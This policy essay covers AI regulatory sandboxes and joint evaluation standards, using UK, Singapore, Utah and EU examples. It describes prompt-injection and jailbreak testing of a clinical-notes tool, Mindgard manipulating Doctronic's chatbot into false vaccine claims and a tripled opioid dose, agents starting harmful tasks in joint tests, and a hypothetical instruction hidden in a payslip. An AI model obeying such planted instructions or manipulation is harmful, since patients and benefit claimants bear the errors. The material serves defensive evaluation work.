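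The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI medical devices. Its first phase, from April 2024 to March 2025, produced four case studies, which appear in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). For the second phase, which ran for another year, MHRA chose seven products from 51 applications, according to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). Four went through "simulation" only, meaning that experts discussed scenarios in a workshop. The other three also had technical tests.

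The most informative of these tests concerns TORTUS, which listens to medical consultations and drafts the clinical notes. A doctor must review the draft before it enters the patient's record, and can also type in extra information. The product has two safeguards. A filter screens this typed text to block prompt injection and requests outside the tool's purpose. A checker then compares the draft with the transcript and the typed text, and removes or rewrites statements that neither supports.

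MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) contains the company's own account of its tests. The company first added a prompt from an earlier internal red-teaming exercise to each of a set of simulated consultations. One prompt asked the tool to include the most likely diagnosis and a treatment plan, which it isn't supposed to provide. The company then ran real consultations through copies of the system with the safeguards on or off. This "shadow" test did not store patients' data or change the notes doctors received.

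A language model judged whether each unsupported statement could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. The table shows the share of notes with at least one such statement.

| Safeguards switched on | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Filter only | 42% | 30% |
| Checker only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The checker clearly helped in both settings. The filter helped against the planted prompts but had no statistically significant effect in real use. The company suggests this is because doctors rarely try to manipulate the tool, which is plausible. But doctors typed something into the box in only 87 of the 580 real consultations analysed. In such a small sample, even a filter that stopped every attack could easily show no benefit if attacks were rare.

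The two safeguards also overlapped. In the company's statistical model of the simulated consultations, lower numbers mean fewer unsupported statements that could affect care. For the baseline type of prompt, the checker alone changes the result by −2.76 and the filter alone by −1.12, but using both adds a correction of +1.22. Adding the filter when the checker is already on therefore changes the result by only +0.10 (−1.12 + 1.22). The checker was probably removing most of the material that the filter would have prevented.

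With both safeguards on, unsafe statements appeared in 10% of notes in the simulated test and 20% of real notes, so a company that ran only the simulated test would have underestimated the problem. Actors and medical trainees had recorded many of the simulated consultations, without the interruptions, background noise and overlapping speech of a busy clinic. MHRA similarly warns that manufacturers may prepare for attacks that rarely happen and miss the ordinary variety of real use. This supports testing for both ordinary use and attacks, since a filter may be worth having even if someone tampers with the notes of only one patient in thousands.

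The exercise was fairly weak as red teaming because the company attacked its own product with prepared prompts and didn't adapt them to the defence. Some of the prompts were hardly attacks, including one that only reported that the patient took vitamins. The company typed in every prompt, although it acknowledges that someone could also speak an instruction aloud. The results also contain a small inconsistency. With both safeguards on, 12% of simulated notes reportedly had a problem in the "other decisions" category, but only 10% had a problem of any kind.

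The company also had a commercial interest in the result. TORTUS is in the lowest-risk class of medical device, for which manufacturers certify themselves, and the study was partly meant to test whether the checker could help keep it there. To its credit, the company published figures suggesting that the tool sometimes performs functions that belong in a higher-risk class. MHRA helped to shape the questions and advised on methods, but the participants carried out all the tests and analysis.

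Both safeguards were already in use before TORTUS entered the Airlock. The fall from 39% to 20% therefore measures the effect of the safeguards, not the sandbox.

The workshops produced softer evidence, some of it useful for safety by design. One participant, Numan, has an AI health coach for people on a weight-loss programme. The experts considered what would happen if the coach could use blood test results, keep a long-term memory and tailor advice to a patient's condition. Each addition looked fairly harmless, but together they made a wellness product resemble a medical device, and disclaimers did little to change that. The MHRA recommends that manufacturers periodically review how features interact instead of approving each one separately.

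Participants also pointed out that doctors may check notes less carefully as a tool becomes more reliable. The MHRA suggests tracking how long doctors spend on each review and how much they edit. Its programme report makes 31 recommendations. About a dozen are for new or clearer guidance, and most of the others are steps for manufacturers and the bodies that certify devices to take themselves, such as testing under realistic conditions.

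Woodnewton, an outside research agency, evaluated the second phase and found that participants liked it but wanted clearer guidance, less administration and more technical AI expertise. The Airlock's technical experts thought tests should last six to twelve months, but companies had only about six months for the whole engagement. The evaluation covered delivery, learning and participants' experience, but did not measure whether patients were safer.

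### Banks in Britain and testers in Singapore

Well-known firms have joined the FCA's AI Live Testing scheme, but the FCA has not yet reported what happened to their products. The FCA (2025) planned two groups of about five to ten firms each. Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms* names seven in the first, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. FX News Group's *Barclays, Experian, Lloyds, and UBS chosen by FCA to live test AI* (2026) lists eight in the second. Their projects include debt advice, credit score insights, money-laundering detection and AI agents that make payments, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing* (2026).

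The firms get help from Advai, which the FCA (2025) describes as a specialist in automated testing and assurance of AI. This is a practical way for a regulator to get skills it lacks. It isn't clear whether Advai attacks the products or mainly advises on how to evaluate them. The second group's tests finish at the end of 2026, and the FCA (2026) promises an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. For an agent that makes payments, the evaluation should report how often someone managed to redirect the money.

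In early 2025, Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, and the AI Verify Foundation, a body that promotes AI testing, set up the Global AI Assurance Pilot, whose sole purpose was outside testing. They paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. The pilot offered no relief from legal duties, so it wasn't a regulatory sandbox in the sense used here.

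The pilot's report, published in May 2025, dealt mostly with how to test. Almost no organisation had suitable test data, so people and AI models had to create realistic, unusual and adversarial cases. The testers often needed to examine intermediate steps inside an application as well as its final answer. They also found AI models useful for grading results, provided people designed the grading carefully and checked it. In July 2025, Singapore followed the pilot with a continuing Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which also covers AI agents and risks such as data leakage and prompt injection. The pilot showed that outsiders can test many kinds of application within a few months, but it did not establish how much safer the applications became.

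### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's best-known pilot gives AI more authority than any of the European schemes. In December 2025 the state agreed to let Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions. The system handles 191 common drugs, and its limits are a good example of safety by design. It can't issue new prescriptions, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances such as opioids.

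Human review is supposed to decrease in three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal. In the second, doctors check 10% of cases, and in the third they check a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of these recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

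For every 1,000 requests, this means the AI would recommend about 720 renewals. The first doctor would hesitate over 65 of them, and neither doctor would approve 22. If nothing else changed in the second phase, a 10% check would include only about two of those 22 on average. These 22 may not be very dangerous, since early reports to the state rated every disagreement between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". The AI also tended to be cautious. Doctors thought 31% of the cases it declined to renew were safe to approve.

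These figures are less reassuring than they look, because the doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case on information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctor might never find out. The sample was also small. A better test would have an independent doctor interview some of the patients without seeing the AI's notes. The state has begun an independent review, which could include such interviews.

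The only published attack came from outside the scheme. In January 2026, researchers at Mindgard, which sells AI red teaming, manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into making false claims about vaccines and tripling the dose of an opioid painkiller. They found this unusually easy, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026). Mindgard says it reported the flaws twice and that Doctronic's support desk closed the report both times without fixing them.

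Doctronic replied that all its programmes exclude controlled substances, whatever appears in a conversation. That is a strong answer for opioids, because a manipulated chatbot still can't dispense them, but a weaker one for the 191 drugs the system can renew, some of which are dangerous for patients with certain conditions. Doctronic also told Axios that it runs ongoing adversarial tests, but gave no results.

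The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* acknowledges Mindgard's red-team report and concludes that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm "to typical users". But red teams test what happens with atypical users. Because Mindgard attacked the public chatbot and not the pilot version, the state could have found out whether the pilot's safeguards hold up by commissioning an attack on that version. It could also have let researchers report flaws directly to the state instead of through the company's support desk.

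Utah's medical licensing board, which learned of the pilot only after it had started, called for its suspension in April 2026. The state refused. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) stressed that doctors were still reviewing every renewal. The board and the state later formed a working group. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, lists several changes to the pilot. An outside party now validates the reported data, the terms of use are clearer about liability, and the system can no longer renew one of the original drugs. The slides don't link any of these changes to the red-team report.

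Utah went further in October 2026, when it approved a Nolla Health system that writes first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. According to Bruce (2026) in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, the state had four such pilots by then and has asked the medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals. In each new pilot, independent testers should attack the version that patients will use before any reduction in human review.

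### What studies of financial sandboxes measured

Financial regulators have run sandboxes for a decade, but Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, finds little empirical research on whether they work. The research she cites links sandboxes with more venture capital for financial technology, but results on competition are mixed.

Cornelli and colleagues (2024), whom Ahern cites, have some of the most careful evidence. They compared earlier entrants to the FCA's sandbox with firms that had not yet entered, which was possible because firms entered at different times. Firms raised about 15% more capital after entry and were also more likely to survive. This is a much better design than counting how many sandbox firms are still in business, because the FCA probably chose promising firms to begin with.

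Funding and company survival are reasonable measures of a scheme meant to promote innovation and competition, but they are poor measures of safety. A lender whose software wrongly rejects people from one neighbourhood may still be profitable, and its investors may never hear of the rejected applicants. A sandbox could even improve safety while reducing survival, if it leads a company to abandon a dangerous product. To learn whether financial sandboxes protect customers, researchers would need to compare complaints, losses, compensation and enforcement cases.

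### Criticisms of sandboxes and the replies

Sandboxes select strong applicants. Spain accepted 12 of 44 applications, and the second phase of the AI Airlock accepted 7 of 51. Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds Banking Group, appears in both groups for AI Live Testing. The German report calls for participants to have capable staff with enough time, thorough documentation and, if necessary, a business plan. Companies without these may have the products that most need testing. The report's justification is that a sandbox should choose cases whose lessons will help others. That is fair if the authority publishes the lessons, but a guide without test results passes on only some of them.

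Ahern adds that sandboxes use a lot of resources to help a few selected firms, while advice centres can reach many more small firms. This is a good objection to a sandbox that mainly gives legal advice, but a weaker one to a sandbox that supplies a red team and a test environment, which an advice centre can't easily replace.

Technical staff are scarce, and the German report and Woodnewton's evaluation both stress the need for them. Authorities can partly solve this by bringing in outsiders, as the FCA did with Advai. However, Germany's pilot had support from an AI research centre and a testing organisation and still ran no technical tests. More engineers would not have helped, because there was no lawful data to test with. Authorities need to arrange data, testers and a product finished enough to test at the same time.

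Critics also worry that a regulator will come to see its participants' success as its own. Ahern describes a tension between promoting innovation and controlling risk. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) argues that the federal Food and Drug Administration should set the rules for AI prescribing, instead of a state commerce department. Utah's medical board also heard about the pilot late. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if an error injures a patient.

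Utah responded by changing the liability terms, bringing in outside checks and putting Mello on its healthcare AI advisory group. This suggests that industry has not captured the scheme. The changes are encouraging, but most published results from Utah and the AI Airlock still come from the companies themselves. Regulators could rely less on company results by having independent testers repeat at least one important result for every product.

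Companies are probably more tempted to look for the most lenient authority, which Ahern calls "sandbox arbitrage", in the United States than in the EU. American states can waive some of their own rules, whereas an EU sandbox can't relax the AI Act. The common rules adopted in November 2026 should also narrow the remaining differences between EU sandboxes. Doctronic says it chose Utah because the state's sandbox was mature and relied on data. That may well be true, and the choice of Utah doesn't by itself show that the company wanted weaker supervision.

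Finally, companies can present their participation as evidence that their products are safe. Utah states that it doesn't endorse any product, and leaving an EU sandbox brings no presumption of conformity. Customers may overlook these caveats, especially when a government minister hands out diplomas. The extra funding that Cornelli and colleagues found suggests that investors, at least, treat admission as a good sign. A simple remedy would be to let companies advertise their participation only if they publish the exit report, including any remaining weaknesses.

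### A study that could show a safety effect

Suppose sandboxes across the EU have 190 suitable applicants and room for half of them. They could allocate the places by lottery within each sector, so that medical products compete only with other medical products. The 95 winners would enter a sandbox, while the other 95 would get the public guides and prepare for the market in the usual way. A lottery is fair when there are too few places, and it prevents authorities from filling the sandboxes with companies that would have done well anyway.

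An independent red team attacks all 190 products when their companies apply, and again just before launch. It spends the same number of days on each product and has the same access to each. In the second round, half the attacks are old and half are new and adaptive. The testers also run ordinary cases to find mistakes that happen without an attacker, such as a hiring tool that marks down applicants for taking parental leave. They aren't told which companies were in a sandbox.

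The comparison group matters because companies outside the sandbox will fix faults too. If the average number of serious faults per product falls from eight to three in the sandbox and from eight to five outside it, the sandbox's estimated effect is a reduction of (8 − 3) − (8 − 5) = 2 faults per product, rather than 5.

The first attack creates an ethical problem because the researchers can't hide a dangerous fault from a company that is about to sell the product. Both groups therefore have to receive the results, which will help the comparison group and make the sandbox look less effective. The study would then measure what supervision adds to a good red-team report. That is still worth knowing, because the report alone might cost much less.

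The numbers in this example come from a standard calculation. Suppose that 60% of products outside the sandbox still have a serious fault at launch, compared with 40% of those inside. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94 products.

That is far more than any sandbox described above has tested, but it is only about seven products from each of the 27 EU member states. A smaller study might be enough if it counted faults instead of just recording whether any remained.

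Faults are only an indirect measure of harm, so the researchers should follow each product for at least a year after release and count harmful incidents per 10,000 decisions. They can't rely on companies to report these incidents, because sandbox participants may have learned to monitor their products better and would appear to have more incidents as a result. Independent reviewers should instead check a random sample of decisions from both groups, along with appeals and complaints.

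Rare incidents are harder to compare. If each product makes 30,000 decisions a year and one in 10,000 causes serious harm, the 95 products outside the sandbox would cause about 285 incidents a year. A 20% reduction would bring the sandbox group to 228. This difference would be fairly clear if the incidents were independent, but one bad product could easily cause 50 of them. The researchers should therefore analyse the results by product as well as in total.

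Researchers should count every company in the group to which the lottery assigned it, even if it leaves the sandbox early or never launches. Otherwise a sandbox could appear successful only because its weakest participants had dropped out. Researchers should record abandoned products separately, since stopping a dangerous one may be the most useful thing a sandbox does.

Authorities that won't accept a lottery could compare participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place, or early groups with later ones, as Cornelli and colleagues did for funding. Both designs are weaker than a lottery but much better than a satisfaction survey. The AI Airlock has funding for three more years from April 2026, long enough to follow products after release. It also turned away 44 applicants in its second phase, some of whom might have agreed to be tested if the regulator had offered them the results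 for free.

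## How can evaluation standards for new safety problems be developed jointly?

A comparison of 190 products from across the EU would only work if all testing teams counted successful attacks in the same way. They have no agreed way to do this yet, and formal standards take years. In February 2023, researchers described how attackers could use web pages and documents for prompt injection. The Commission requested standards for the AI Act that May, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The cybersecurity standard is due in January 2027, almost four years after the researchers described the attack, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

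Without waiting for formal standards, sandbox authorities could agree on a rough test within months, try it in several laboratories, and pass what they learn to the committees that write those standards.

### Who writes the standards

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally set essential requirements and left the technical details to harmonised standards, as the European Ombudsman explains. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards for the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission requested standards, including risk management, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. National standards bodies have 12 weeks to vote and comment on a draft. A finished standard gives a presumption of compliance only after the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal.

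JTC 21 has finished only one of the standards the Commission requested, the one on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026, more than three years after the request. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says its reference was expected to appear in the Official Journal later that year. The standard deals mainly with how a provider organises its work, so complying with it doesn't show whether a particular tool will act on instructions in a payslip.

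The other texts are at various stages:

| Text | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted in July 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Draft; Serbia's comment period closed in January 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026; publication due in January 2027 |
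| ETSI EN 304 223 | Basic security of AI models and systems | Published |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | Red teaming | In development |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests | Draft released for comment in early 2026 |

Some of these drafts are very late. The cybersecurity draft went out for comment more than eight months after its target date, and the logging draft was delayed by more than 15 months, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. The draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out in the same month. JTC 21 has plenty of other work. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published documents and 35 in development.

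The cybersecurity draft is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational measure achieves its goal for a given vulnerability. A sandbox authority badly needs such criteria. The accuracy and robustness draft, which the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025) summarises, contains high-level requirements that apply across sectors, so it is unlikely to set an acceptable error rate for benefit claims.

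ETSI, a third European standards body, moved faster, turning a British government code of practice from January 2025 into a European standard in about a year. The standard calls for security testing before release and recommends independent testers, but it sets no maximum attack success rate, and following it does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. ISO and IEC, the main global standards bodies, are working on red teaming as part of a series on AI testing.

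In the United States, NIST (2026) has published draft practices for automated benchmarks. It has also experimented with "zero drafts", early texts that it discusses publicly and then offers to standards bodies so that their committees don't have to start from scratch.

### From one finding to a standard

The benefits tool shows how authorities could get from a single failure to a shared standard. The test figures here are invented.

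In one country's sandbox, a red team hides an instruction in a payslip. The tool then reports a lower income than the payslip shows, which raises the recommended payment. The authority describes the failure in one page, covering the type of application, what the attacker could change, what the tool did wrong and what the mistake would cost. It leaves out the company's name and the wording of the attack. The exit report may stay confidential, so the authority sends this page to the model's supplier and every other sandbox authority within two weeks.

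A laboratory then builds a repeatable test with 400 made-up claims that hide an instruction in 40 different ways. Each claim has a clean copy with the same facts but no hidden instruction. An attack succeeds if the tool recommends a higher payment for the claim with the instruction than for its clean copy. Without the clean copies, testers might blame an attack for a mistake the tool makes anyway. They should also run each clean copy twice to see how often the recommendation changes by chance.

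Three laboratories in different countries try the test on the same version of the tool. They record 12, 20 and 44 successes, or 3%, 5% and 11%. If two laboratories each test *n* claims and find success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of the difference is

√([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*),

assuming the runs are independent. For 3% and 5% this is about 1.4 percentage points, so a gap of two points could easily be chance. The gap between 5% and 11% is more than three standard errors, so the laboratories compare their logs. They discover that the third one counted every change to the draft letter, including harmless changes in wording. After rescoring, it has 18 successes (4.5%).

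Now the authorities can agree on a measure and a limit. Suppose they allow four successful attacks in 400, or 1%. A tool with four could still have a true success rate of 2.3%, the 95% upper bound. To show with the same confidence that the true rate is below 1%, the tool would have to withstand all 400 attacks. The authorities therefore need to specify whether the limit applies to the observed rate or the upper bound. They should also repeat the warning that 400 attempts based on 40 ideas are not 400 independent tests, and they need to set a limit on errors in the clean claims.

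Guidance could follow within a year of the original finding. It should have a version number and an expiry date, since attackers will change their methods. After the test has been used for another year, the authorities can give JTC 21 the method, the results and figures on how much results differ between laboratories. The formal standard should cover the parts that change slowly, such as how to build paired claims, score them and report the results. The attacks should go in a separate collection that laboratories can update every few months without revising the standard.

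### When institutes ran the same tests

Real laboratories have already disagreed for reasons as mundane as the one in this example. In November 2024, several governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which now has ten members and is called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the network's first exercise, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public tests on the same model, Llama 3.1 405B.

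| Institute | School maths, first score | School maths, final score | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 |

The maths scores initially differed by up to 6.5 percentage points. The institutes shared their code and logs and found two causes: how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text, and how much text they let the model produce while reasoning. Singapore's score for the same model then rose by 6.3 points.

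The 9.4-point gap on the reading test had a different cause. No team had made a mistake, but the American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams used basic instructions.

A product in a sandbox already comes with its own instructions, so this disagreement should mostly disappear. Differences in the attackers' effort could easily cause a new one, so a joint test has to specify how much time and access the attackers get, as well as which claims they test.

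*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's second exercise, which covered ten languages and two models. Singapore ran the main tests, and institutes with speakers of each language checked the answers. The human verdicts differed from those of an AI judge on more than 5% of answers in six of the languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. In the most common kind of disagreement, the model gave a warning but then supplied the harmful information, and the AI judge accepted the answer.

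Agents were even harder to judge. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a third exercise, in which two models were tested on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks tested for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and some included prompt injection. Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. In one task, the agent was asked to move money out of stolen accounts, and the AI judges classified the request as harmless. In others, an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. The human annotators counted this as a failure, but some AI judges did not.

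With errors this large, an authority can't use an AI judge to enforce a 1% limit unless people check its verdicts. The payslip test largely avoids the problem because a simple program can compare two payments.

Faulty tests can also make an agent look safer than it is. When a user's request was harmless but an attacker had planted an instruction, both models did better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian annotators suspected that the models were worse at following the attacker's instructions in Farsi, partly because many of the translated tools didn't work. They expected both models to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A joint test therefore needs to check that the application can do the task at all.

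Britain's institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the cybersecurity part of the third exercise. They changed one setting at a time, such as the randomness of the model's answers or the tools available, and found that most changes made little difference. But one task gave the agent the wrong name for a file, which caused four of its ten attempts to fail. In the analysis in the report on the exercise, one model got worse as randomness increased and the other didn't, but the report's summary swaps the two.

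These exercises are weaker evidence of agreement between countries than their size suggests, because Singapore ran the main tests in both language studies. Most participants also came from high-income countries, with Kenya the main exception. Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, and the Hindi team replaced the tasks' references to M-Pesa, a payment service widely used in Kenya, with an Indian equivalent. A wider membership would help the network notice tests that work in only one place.

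AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight basic points on which the members agree, such as defining a test's purpose beforehand, reporting uncertainty and checking transcripts for faults. How to test complete systems, which sandboxes most need to know, was still an open question in February 2026. Later that year the network finished its first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, getting the best performance out of a model and keeping logs, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

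### Test modules for every sandbox

Once the payslip test exists, each sandbox still has to install it, run it and report the results in a form that others can use. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) proposes free, open-source software for this, built around a shared catalogue of tests and a common format for results.

In a sandbox, the provider would fill in a questionnaire, and a language model would turn the answers into a standard profile of the application, which people could correct. A technical tester would choose tests from the catalogue in consultation with the provider, and the authority could insist on a minimum set. The software can run on the provider's own computers if the data can't leave the company. It converts the results into the common format and produces separate versions of the report for different readers.

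An authority in Portugal could then compare its results with Finland's without converting one spreadsheet into another. This would also help sandboxes support shared testing tools, which is one of their tasks under Article 58. The catalogue had ten working modules when the researchers described it, covering the safety of language models and the performance of conventional machine learning.

The proposal leaves room for national and sectoral differences. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025), an earlier framework, divides a company's time in a sandbox into 29 activities and recommends technical testing as the normal route for high-risk systems. In one of its examples, however, a company with a high-risk recruitment tool skips this testing because it is confident in its own tests. Authorities should not let real companies skip it for that reason.

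The researchers tried part of the software in an EUSAiR pilot. An Italian start-up had built an assistant that helps organisations assess data protection risks in English, French and Italian. StrongREJECT, a standard set of attacks, succeeded against the assistant in what Buscemi and colleagues call a "non-trivial proportion" of cases. The company added safeguards, and the results improved in a second run. The test report became an appendix to the official exit report.

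This is a rare published example of a sandbox project that attacked a product, repaired it and tested it again, but the evidence is limited. The researchers give no success rates and mention no adaptive attackers. They ran the tests outside the new software and imported the results, so, as they acknowledge, the pilot mainly showed that the common format and the reports worked.

They also describe StrongREJECT as a prompt-injection benchmark, although its creators designed it for jailbreaks. A jailbreak test doesn't measure resistance to prompt injection, because an assistant can refuse every harmful request and still obey an instruction in a payslip. If a shared catalogue lists a test under the wrong heading, every sandbox that relies on it will repeat the mistake, so somebody has to check what each module measures. The project team currently does this. It plans to accept outside modules,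 with a badge for those that pass a published checklist, but hasn't settled which public authority, if any, should confirm that a test covers a particular legal requirement.

Choosing the tests creates another conflict of interest. Buscemi and colleagues warn that a provider with influence over the selection can make a product look good by leaving tests out. Their software records the selection in the report, so an authority can see what is missing. It would be better still if the authority chose the core tests and the provider could add others.

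### Drafting with industry in Singapore

Singapore's regulator, IMDA, has shown how to write guidance while companies are still learning to test. In May 2025 it used lessons from the pilot that paired 17 organisations with outside testers to publish a draft "starter kit" for testing language-model applications, and asked for comments. The draft covered four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, data leaks and adversarial prompts. All four apply to the benefits tool, which might make up an income, insult a claimant, reveal another claimant's file or follow instructions hidden in a doctored payslip.

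Singapore's AI safety institute later wrote for the international network about testing complete systems. According to AISI's summary, the institute discusses realistic test environments, representative data and measures that cover both the result and how the system reached it. It also suggests combining fixed rules, AI judges and people when grading. Companies that have recently tested a real product can point out which of these steps are impractical, which a regulator working alone might not discover until much later.

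However, the guidance is voluntary, so careless companies can ignore it, and the companies in the pilot had already agreed to let outsiders test their products. An EU authority could write similar guidance into a sandbox plan, and a company that ignored it would then risk losing its protection from fines.

### Who should decide?

Companies need a large role because they know the most about their products and the attacks on them. A model supplier with thousands of customers may see a new kind of prompt injection long before any authority does. But companies also gain from weak standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's members worked for companies or consultancies.

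National bodies vote on the drafts, and other groups also take part. Smith counts 17 partner and liaison organisations, including trade unions, equality bodies and the consumer group ANEC, which has contributed to the quality management standard from the beginning. This only partly answers criticism of the process, because liaison organisations can comment on drafts but not vote on them, and small charities can't spare an engineer for three years of meetings.

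Authorities could reduce industry's influence without losing its expertise by separating the design of a test from the choice of the limit that products must meet. Companies should help design the test, because a badly designed test produces misleading results for everyone. People with no product to sell should set the limit, and public money should pay for their time. Any company that argues for a looser limit should have to disclose how its own product scores.

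It is harder to agree on how much to publish, because outsiders can't check secret attacks and developers can train their products against published ones. AISI reports that Canada's AI safety institute argues for as much transparency as possible about aims and methods, while withholding dangerous data and details of jailbreaks. For the payslip test, the authorities could publish the scoring rules, the clean claims and about a quarter of the attacks. Several laboratories would hold the remaining attacks and replace some of them every few months. If a tool fails on 1% of the published attacks but 9% of similar unpublished ones, its developer has probably trained it on the published attacks.

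Companies have a reasonable interest in keeping a weakness confidential until they fix it, but this need not delay a description of the failure for long. The authority can publish the description without the company's name, then give the company a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, before publishing more detail.

The text of the standard should be free, so that a twenty-person company doesn't have to pay to find out what the law requires of it. Standards bodies traditionally sell their documents to help fund their work. *Making digital regulation work* (2025) discusses the Malamud case under the heading of unjustifiable costs. In that case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that the public interest in access to certain harmonised standards outweighed the reasons for withholding them, because such standards form part of EU law.

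People also disagree about common thresholds. A single limit is easy to understand and stops companies from looking for the most lenient country. But a 1% attack success rate may be tolerable if the attack only reorders a caseworker's queue, and far too high if it exposes thousands of medical files. Buscemi and colleagues conclude that nobody can set suitable metrics and thresholds for every engagement in advance. Even whether a request is harmful can depend on the country. In the network's second exercise, one prompt involved copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but its copyright had expired in Canada, where the annotators were.

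The best compromise is a common method with different limits. Every sandbox would use the same definition of a successful attack, the same paired claims and the same report format, and each sector's authority would set the limit according to the harm a successful attack could do. For the most serious failures, such as disclosing another person's file, the countries should agree on a minimum standard that no authority can relax. Above that minimum, an authority that allows 3% where its neighbours allow 1% should publish its reasons.
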